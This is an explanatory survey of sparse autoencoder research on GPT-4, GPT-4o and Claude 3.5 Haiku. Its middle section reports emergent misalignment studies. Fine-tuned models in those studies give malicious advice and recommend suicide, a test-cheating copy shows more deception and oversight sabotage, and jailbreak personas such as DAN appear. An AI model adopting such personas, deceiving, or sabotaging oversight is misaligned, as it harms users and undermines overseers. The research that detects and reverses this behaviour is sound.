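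### The TopK rule

An L1 penalty keeps the number of active features low only indirectly, by charging for the size of each activation. The TopK rule limits the number itself:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. With values of 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and $k = 2$, the output is 2.0, 1.1, 0 and 0. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$.

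Removing the L1 penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believed had harmed their SAEs. Gao and colleagues checked this on trained SAEs by fixing which features were active and searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. The activations rose on average in the L1 SAE, but in the TopK SAE they moved less and showed no upward bias. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage was not L1's only weakness.

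TopK also lets researchers choose the sparsity in advance, so they can compare SAEs of different sizes at the same $k$. With L1, they have to adjust $\lambda$ and see how many features end up active.

The rule gives every token exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated its context, which the team thought was probably not ideal. An SAE can also overfit to its $k$. When the team allowed more active features after training, reconstruction improved slightly and then got substantially worse. In the forum thread *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one researcher wrote that TopK had consistently beaten the alternatives in small tests before the big run, but that they didn't know which $k$ gives the most interpretable features.

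Delisle and Tan later found a less obvious drawback of TopK, which is that it doesn't distinguish between one feature that points along a dominant direction and several that point partly along it and cancel each other elsewhere. In their SAEs on GPT-2, only about 6% of the 50 most important features had a match in a second training run. Adding a penalty on activation size raised this to about 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. They trained without OpenAI's normalization, so the GPT-4 SAE may not have the problem to the same degree. Nobody has published a second training run of that SAE to compare it with.

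### Keeping features alive

Dead features become more common as SAEs grow. In one test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the features died without countermeasures. The team found two countermeasures that worked.

One technique is to initialize each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Each feature then responds to the direction it writes, so its contribution to the reconstruction is useful from the first step. The two directions can diverge during training.

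The other is an extra loss, called AuxK, that gives dead features something to learn. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The dead features with the largest values, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of this error, and training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. Ordinarily a feature that never makes the top $k$ gets no training signal and stays dead. AuxK pulls it towards whatever the live features are missing, for about 10% more computation.

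With both measures, only 7% of the features in the 16-million SAE were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's SAE, twice the size, had 11.7 million. The gap somewhat overstates OpenAI's advantage, because AuxK typically revived features that had been silent for 10 million tokens, the same threshold the team used to count features as dead. A live feature can also be useless to a human reader. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that many features were still hard to interpret, and that many were active with no clear pattern.

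### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how error changes with resources such as compute. Gao and colleagues measured an SAE's error relative to always guessing the average activation, so an error of 1 means the SAE does no better than that guess and 0 means perfect reconstruction.

They first gave each SAE a fixed compute budget. The lowest error on GPT-4 followed

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

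where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At one hundred-thousandth of that compute, the formula gives an error of 0.24. At $C = 1$ it gives 0.15. If the curve held that far beyond the data, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still miss about 15% of the variance at a single layer.

The team considered this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because the features matter more than the reconstruction, and a larger SAE can reconstruct better just by having more features to choose from. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted a joint law in the number of features $n$ and the number of active features $k$:

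$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

For an SAE with 131,072 features, 32 of them active, $\ln n$ is 11.78 and $\ln k$ is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, and $e^{-1.514}$ is 0.220. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, and $e^{-1.615}$ is 0.199. The predicted error is the sum of the two exponentials, 0.419, so this SAE would leave about 42% of the variance unexplained.

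The first term shrinks slowly as the SAE grows. Doubling the number of features cuts it by about 11% and lowers the total error from 0.419 to 0.395. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the total to 0.336. Under the law, matching that improvement with $k$ still at 32 would take about 2.4 million features, nearly nineteen times as many. The law holds only while $k$ is well below the model's width, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width.

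The second term does not depend on $n$, so the formula puts a floor on the error however many features the SAE has. This surprised the team, because a large enough SAE could in principle memorize a direction for every possible activation. They suspect that the activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, some with little or none for an SAE to use. On random noise with GPT-2's width, the error fell with an exponent of only about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on GPT-2's real activations. Part of the apparent floor may therefore be error that is still falling, but too slowly to detect.

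Gao and colleagues fitted the law at one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version without the floor to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. The exponent for $n$ varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted it better than depth alone. In experiments on artificial data, the rate at which the error fell depended on how many independent ways the data could vary locally, while the error left in the largest SAEs depended on how curved the data was. Curvature may therefore also contribute to GPT-4's floor, because an SAE reconstructs activations from straight directions.

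The coefficients don't seem to carry over between settings either. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added two terms to the formula and fitted it closely to SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 features. The constant in its first exponent was −3.60, although the added terms make a direct comparison with −0.50 unfair.

### Larger models need more features

Gao and colleagues then held $k$ at 32 and trained SAEs on models across the GPT-4 series. On larger models, an SAE needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

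This fits the idea that larger models represent more concepts, but the fixed $k$ allows another explanation. Suppose a token activates 40 equally strong, perpendicular features in a small model and 80 in a large one. An SAE that uses 32 of them can account for 80% of the activation's squared length in the small model, but only 40% in the large one. A bigger SAE can make up some of the difference by learning single features for combinations of concepts that often occur together. The large model's SAE would then need more features because more concepts are active at once, even if both models represented the same concepts.

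*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some features moved from larger SAEs into smaller ones added information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others mostly re-expressed what it already had, using fewer active features per token. Larger models are also usually wider, so 32 directions cover a smaller share of their space.

The result therefore links model size to how hard the activations are to compress, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from extra concepts. Comparing the errors of SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet would not show which model is larger, because the two teams used different relative depths, sparsity rules and normalization. Even within the GPT-4 series, the published scale gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so matching an error to a model would not reveal the model's absolute compute.

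### Ten percent of the compute and 98.2% of the loss

Reconstruction error weights every direction in the residual stream equally, but the model may rely heavily on a direction that contributes little variance. The team therefore tested how the SAE's errors affect GPT-4's predictions. When they replaced the real activations at that layer with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

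The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier studies used. In the notation of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), that score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where CE is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero, replaced by the reconstruction, or left alone. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no harm, and 0 means it is as bad as deleting the activations altogether.

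Zeroing the residual stream five sixths of the way through a model removes nearly everything computed so far, so the loss becomes enormous and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's normal loss, its loss with zeroed activations, or its loss with the SAE, but hypothetical values show the effect. If the normal loss were 2.0 and the loss with zeroed activations were 12.0, a score of 98.2% would put the loss with the SAE at 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is tiny next to the increase of 10 from zeroing, but language models improve slowly with compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by 0.18, using the SAE would cancel that improvement.

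The two published figures also imply that the older measure is lenient. The SAE does 1.8% as much damage as zeroing the layer, and the same damage as training with a tenth of the compute. Zeroing the layer is therefore about 56 times as harmful as cutting the compute tenfold (1 / 0.018).

The 10% figure is the more informative one, but it is based on average loss, which doesn't show which abilities the SAE damaged. A model trained with a tenth of the compute might be nearly as good at grammar and much worse at rare facts or long arguments, so the figure doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge. The team trained the SAE on stretches of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior. The figure also covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at many layers would presumably do more harm.

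*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the result as a serious concern about the accuracy of SAEs as interpretability tools. Part of the loss arose because the team lacked the compute to train the 16-million SAE until its error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for this grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so an SAE 128 times larger needs about 23 times as many tokens. More training would have narrowed the gap, but the floor in the scaling laws suggests it would not have closed it. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

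Zaher and colleagues cite a finding that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can raise the model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. If that holds for GPT-4, the part of its activations that the SAE misses is more important than its share of the variance suggests.

### Results that come only from GPT-2 small

A footnote in the paper explains that each result either looked similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 models or came from only one of them. Readers have to work out which applies:

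| Finding | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Joint law for error in $n$ and $k$ | GPT-4 |
| Larger models need more features for the same error | GPT-4 series |
| Loss equal to that of a model with 10% of the compute | GPT-4 |
| Features match known concepts better than single coordinates do | Both |
| TopK harms the model's predictions less than other designs | Both, with less confidence on GPT-4 |
| How the choice of layer affects the SAE | GPT-2 small |
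| How well simple patterns explain features | GPT-2 small |
| Removing a feature affects relatively few output tokens | GPT-2 small |
| Steering with a feature | GPT-2 small |

The layer sweep was done on GPT-2 small, but it is the result most easily misattributed to GPT-4, because the team refers to it when explaining why they read GPT-4 five sixths of the way through the network. In the sweep, reconstruction got harder with depth until the last two layers, then got easier. Simple token patterns explained features better in early layers, while features in later layers matched known concepts more closely and affected fewer output tokens. SAEs on the last layer looked worse, so the team settled on layer 8. They published no such comparison for GPT-4, so its best layer for an SAE could be at a different relative depth.

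Most tests of feature quality also used GPT-2 small. In one, the team automatically explained each feature as a set of short token patterns, then ran GPT-2 with activations predicted from those patterns. At best, this beat a model that predicts each token only from the previous one, which is a very weak baseline. In another test, removing a single feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream. Suppressing a profanity feature made GPT-2 produce much less profanity.

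For GPT-4, the main test of feature quality used 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or whether a person is alive. For each task, the team looked for the single feature that best separated the two classes. The features separated the classes better than individual coordinates of the residual stream did, and they improved as the SAE trained, although training did not use the labels.

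The team also describes GPT-4 features that respond to one concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI's announcement shows a feature that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Gao and colleagues do not report using these features to steer GPT-4, so the evidence that GPT-4 uses them is weaker than the evidence for Claude's bridge or addition features. They add that many features, "especially in GPT-4", were active on text that did not fit a single meaning.

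### The conference version

Gao and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The conference version has the same results for GPT-4, including the scaling-law coefficients, the 7% of dead features, the 10% of compute and the 98.2% score, and adds nothing about the model's architecture.

The team removed a section on using more active features after training than during it, along with the modified TopK loss that had made this possible. They also fixed a sign error in the formula for the classification tasks that would have rewarded wrong answers. In a new caption, they say more frankly that the token-pattern explanations leave most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained.

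The most useful addition is a set of six example features. The team picked three by hand and drew three at random, but the captions don't name the model. The hand-picked features respond to receptors for dopamine and related chemicals, to comparisons, and to ratification in several languages. The random ones are plainer. Judging by the printed passages, they respond to the word "academy", to comments in computer code, and to the word "by". Two of these three look like single-word features, which Heap and colleagues also found in networks with random parameters.

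## Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4 study measured how well an SAE could reconstruct the model's activations, but it tied few features to the model's behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025) instead started from a change in the behavior of GPT-4o, a production model, and looked for the features responsible for it.

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered the change earlier that year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that all contained security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The same code presented as material for a security course had much less effect, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

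### Training on bad advice

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong answers in other fields had a similar effect to fine-tuning on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

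The researchers tested the copies with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The original GPT-4o scored 0%. Copies trained on insecure code scored about 18 to 20%, and copies trained on wrong advice in four of the fields scored 56 to 71%. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

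Fine-tuning GPT-4o on mistakes made by real people did not have the same effect. This human-written data included wrong solutions to math problems and vulnerable code from public projects. Some of the fine-tuned models scored high for misalignment but were also incoherent. When the team excluded incoherent models, misalignment fell below 1%.

### Comparing activations before and after

The team used OpenAI's TopK recipe, with 64 active features per token, to train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the residual stream of the GPT-4o base model, at what they call the middle layer. The SAE had about an eighth as many features as the GPT-4 SAE but was trained on more than three times as much text, 136 billion tokens, in passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. The longer passages may have helped, because many of the features that mattered follow the tone of a long passage rather than particular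 words.

They then applied this SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o and computed, for each feature $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average activation on the evaluation prompts, after or before fine-tuning. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. The team averaged the change over nine misaligned copies, ranked all 2.1 million features by it, and kept the top 1,000.

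A feature's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they found the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. That left ten features with strong effects. The table lists the top five, each numbered by its rank in the original comparison. The last column gives each feature's rank when the team repeated the comparison on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the evaluation prompts.

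| Feature | Text that activates it | Misalignment when steered | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | 57% | 58 |
| 89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 43% | 73 |
| 31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% | 45 |
| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% | 47 |
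| 340, "what not to do" | The opposite of common sense, told sarcastically | 15% | 795 |

The passages that most activate the toxic persona feature include a wartime transcript in which a German fighter pilot jokes about firing on a crowd. In chat data, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Persona jailbreaks activate it more than ordinary requests in 96% of comparisons, and more than other kinds of jailbreaks in 93%. The team therefore thinks the feature represents a type of character rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

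### Steering in both directions

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made 57% of its replies misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned copies improved their behavior by varying amounts. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

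Steering with the feature also doesn't reproduce every effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o steered with it scored 54% on a test of illegal recommendations but 0% on a test of factual errors, where copies fine-tuned on wrong advice scored between 61% and 92%. Steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did produce false answers, so several features probably contribute to the fine-tuned copies' behavior.

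Another experiment helps explain why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. The team activated the feature in the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way to reduce the model's loss when training on wrong advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters would also give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as telling someone to rob a bank.

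### Detecting misalignment and undoing it

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the copies trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. This result overstates how well the feature would work on an unfamiliar model, because the team had selected it using many of the same copies.

When the team mixed correct and incorrect data, the toxic persona feature rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, while misalignment didn't appear in the evaluation until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The team also trained a copy of GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated on automated tests. This copy scored 0% on the main evaluation, but the feature rose, and separate tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature might therefore work as an early warning, although a developer who saw it rise would still need other tests to find out what had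 gone wrong.

Undoing the misalignment took little data. The team fine-tuned a copy trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, on secure code in batches of four examples. Its score fell to 4.1% after 10 steps and 0.1% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which was unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in 35 steps.

Retraining did not fully restore these copies' activations or coding. In the copy retrained on health advice, the toxic persona feature remained above its original level, and that copy wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field seems to suppress the broad misbehavior more than it reverses the original training.

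### What the study discloses about OpenAI's models

The paper gives less information about GPT-4o's architecture than the GPT-4 study gives about GPT-4's. It describes the depth as "the middle layer" without a layer number, and a later OpenAI post uses the even vaguer "a middle layer". The list of training settings leaves out the SAE's size relative to the model's width, the reconstruction error and the number of dead features.

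The study is more informative about training than about architecture. Features from an SAE trained on the base model can steer the chat model, so OpenAI's post-training must have left at least some of the base model's directions usable. This is evidence about GPT-4o itself, even if the features aren't the model's own units.

GPT-4o's pretraining data remains unclear. The SAE was trained on text from "the pre-training distribution", which the team doesn't describe. The passages they print come from two public datasets: WebText, which OpenAI collected for GPT-2, and a set of chatbot conversations. One appendix attributes the WebText passages to "our pretraining dataset", but a footnote says the dataset used for interpretation differs from the one used to train the SAE. The passages show what kind of text activates the toxic persona feature, but they can't show which documents GPT-4o learned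 it from.

OpenAI also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it uses for internal evaluations. It made the GPT-4o version by removing refusals of harmful requests from the post-training data and then training the model to answer every query. This version scored 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning on wrong advice. About half of its misaligned replies recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems, a behavior OpenAI had not known about. Fine-tuning on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as the safety-trained version, so safety training did not cause the effect and gave little protection against it.

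The team also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In fine-tuning, a model imitates thousands of bad answers, but here o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. It still became misaligned, and the helpful-only version substantially more so. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training can draw on a representation already in the model, since a score carries too little information to teach a new character in detail.

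Some of the misaligned models' chains of thought mention a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a well-known jailbreak character. This fits the persona account, but the paper doesn't report applying an SAE to o3-mini, so it is unknown whether o3-mini has a direction like GPT-4o's toxic persona. The paper also doesn't explain how the two models' architectures are related.

### What a comparison adds to a catalogue

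A catalogue of features, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, covers what a model can represent but not what it is inclined to do. A before-and-after comparison can reveal more, because it identifies which features changed when the behavior changed. The comparison also partly addresses the objection that SAE features may reflect the text rather than the model. Both measurements use the same text and SAE, so a feature that merely reflects the text should be about equally active in each.

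As with Claude's features, successful steering with the toxic persona direction doesn't show that GPT-4o uses that exact direction, and the ten strongest features point in more similar directions than random features do.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehavior, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by a short, narrow fine-tuning run. Full post-training changes many things at once, which could make the important features harder to find. Encouragingly, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features all ranked in the top 100 on fine-tuning data, without the evaluation prompts. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and the team still needed the evaluation to identify which features caused misalignment.

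A fixed SAE also has no feature for a direction that the base model never used, so if fine-tuning created one, the SAE would miss it or spread it over existing features. The finding that fine-tuning amplifies existing characters is therefore partly a result of the method.

### OpenAI's later work on GPT-4o and attribution

The original ranking selected features whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of them concern explanations, advice or answers to questions. Strengthening the one that fell most, the "assistant persona" feature, brought the rates of misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned copy.

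In chat data, this feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Like the assistant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, it seems to reuse something learned in pretraining. Many of the features that restored good behavior caused little bad behavior when the team suppressed them in the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it.

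Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed a different weakness, which is that the features that change most need not be the ones that matter. Their method estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot w_i)\,\big((x - \bar x)\cdot w_i\big).$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one token, $\bar x$ is its average over many prompts, $w_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the reply. The score is high when the activation is unusually far along the feature's direction and moving it further would make the reply more likely. Templeton and colleagues used a similar estimate to find the features that contributed to the answer "Sacramento".

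Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on inaccurate health information. Each pair had a misaligned and an acceptable reply to the same prompt, and they calculated how much each feature's score differed between the two. The 100 features with the largest differences included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 features whose activation had changed most. The researchers got the same result with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

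The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers call it "provocative", and heated political arguments activate it most. Its effect suggests that a general tendency toward extreme language can produce much of what looks like an evil character. The researchers don't name the models they studied, so this isn't necessarily a finding about GPT-4o. Attribution doesn't require an earlier version of the model, but it still requires prompts that sometimes elicit the bad behavior.

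### Replications on open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) report similar features in two models with public architectures. They began their work before they knew of OpenAI's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and found features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten such features from a single layer significantly reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

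They also found two reasons for caution. In Llama, the same features became considerably more active after training on *good* medical advice, though less so than after training on bad advice. SAEs trained on pretraining text also yielded substantially fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chats. OpenAI used only pretraining text, so its SAE may lack features that matter in GPT-4o.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four models, including Gemma 3 27B. Steering that model with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also steered with random features that had shifted about as much as the selected ones. Average misalignment was 0.06–0.20% with the random features and 2.2–4.6% with the selected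 ones. The labels therefore helped identify features that cause misalignment, but only about a fifth of the selected features did so, and a feature's rank by activation change did not predict its effect.

Studies of open models can also give exact layer numbers. Vetter and colleagues did most of their steering at layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 28 in Qwen, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and 31 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. These layers are between a third and just over half of the way through the models, so OpenAI's choice of a middle layer looks sensible, but they don't indicate how many layers GPT-4o has.

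To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, which agrees with OpenAI's results on human data. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did, at rates of up to about 10%. The researchers can't tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. They raise the possibility that pretraining supplies the character and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role.

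*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the relevant directions exist before the bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded which directions in the residual stream differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so misalignment may have disappeared because the model had no bad behavior to generalize. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through instruction training, so it is unclear whether the directions date from pretraining. *Transplanting,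 inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports a persona direction that causes emergent misalignment in other Qwen2.5 models.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a different explanation: fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing various characters, before and after training on insecure code. This evidence comes from the models' behavior rather than their activations. The two explanations are compatible, because a model in which one character is too strongly active might also play all the others badly.

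## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies of Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each examined the residual stream at a single depth. They found features but couldn't trace how one feature leads to another as the model produces an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method that traces those steps through all of a model's layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests much of it on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and described as its lightweight production model.

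### A sparse substitute for the MLPs

An SAE reconstructs the activation vector it receives. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of the computation, with sparse features in place of neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a tool for tracing circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the transcoder computes

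$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over all layers, plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

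where $w_i^\ell$ contains all the directions that feature $i$ writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger, unlike under the L1 penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter, because models often reinforce the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

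The largest transcoders for the two models compare as follows:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training data | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

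Haiku's 30 million features cover the whole model, whereas the 34 million SAE features for Claude 3 Sonnet all came from one layer. Haiku's transcoder left almost twice as much error as the research model's, despite having three times as many features. This is consistent with Haiku being larger and having more to represent, but the gap doesn't measure how much larger it is, because the team used different data and sparsity settings for the two models.

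### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can run a model with all of its MLP outputs replaced by the transcoder's reconstructions. In the 18-layer model, this left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so very easy tokens did not inflate the score.

The substitute agrees with the original model half the time, and its errors compound from layer to layer, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore built a corrected version. They ran the original model and recorded its attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one) and the divisors it used for normalization. They held both fixed, then added back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but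 the correction guarantees this match, so it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

Once attention and normalization are fixed, features affect each other linearly. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum of these effects on a feature is its value before the threshold.

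An attribution graph diagrams these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the errors. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, because the error's source can't be traced through the transcoder.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team prunes the graph. They ignore signs and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of scaled connections, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

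$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly 90% of the nodes. Hundreds can remain, so they group similar features by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

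The attribution graph contains both a route through Texas and a weaker direct route from Dallas to the answer. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin".

Some invented numbers show how the influence calculation compares the routes:

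| Node | Share of its input from each source |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" 60%, Texas 30%, Dallas 10% |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 50%, "say a capital" 40%, error 10% |
| Texas | Dallas 80%, error 20% |

Texas influences the output directly and through "say Austin", for a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Dallas has an influence of 0.1 through the shortcut and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through Texas, for a total of 0.58. Most of Dallas's influence in this example therefore passes through Texas.

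The graph describes the substitute model, so the team checked it against Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

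The switch to Sacramento is the best evidence here that Haiku uses the intermediate fact. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, the first direct effect of an intervention is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. The later effects and the answer were not guaranteed in this way. The Sacramento result also goes further than the Kobe Bryant example in Claude 3 Sonnet, where all the features came from one layer and their order was unknown.

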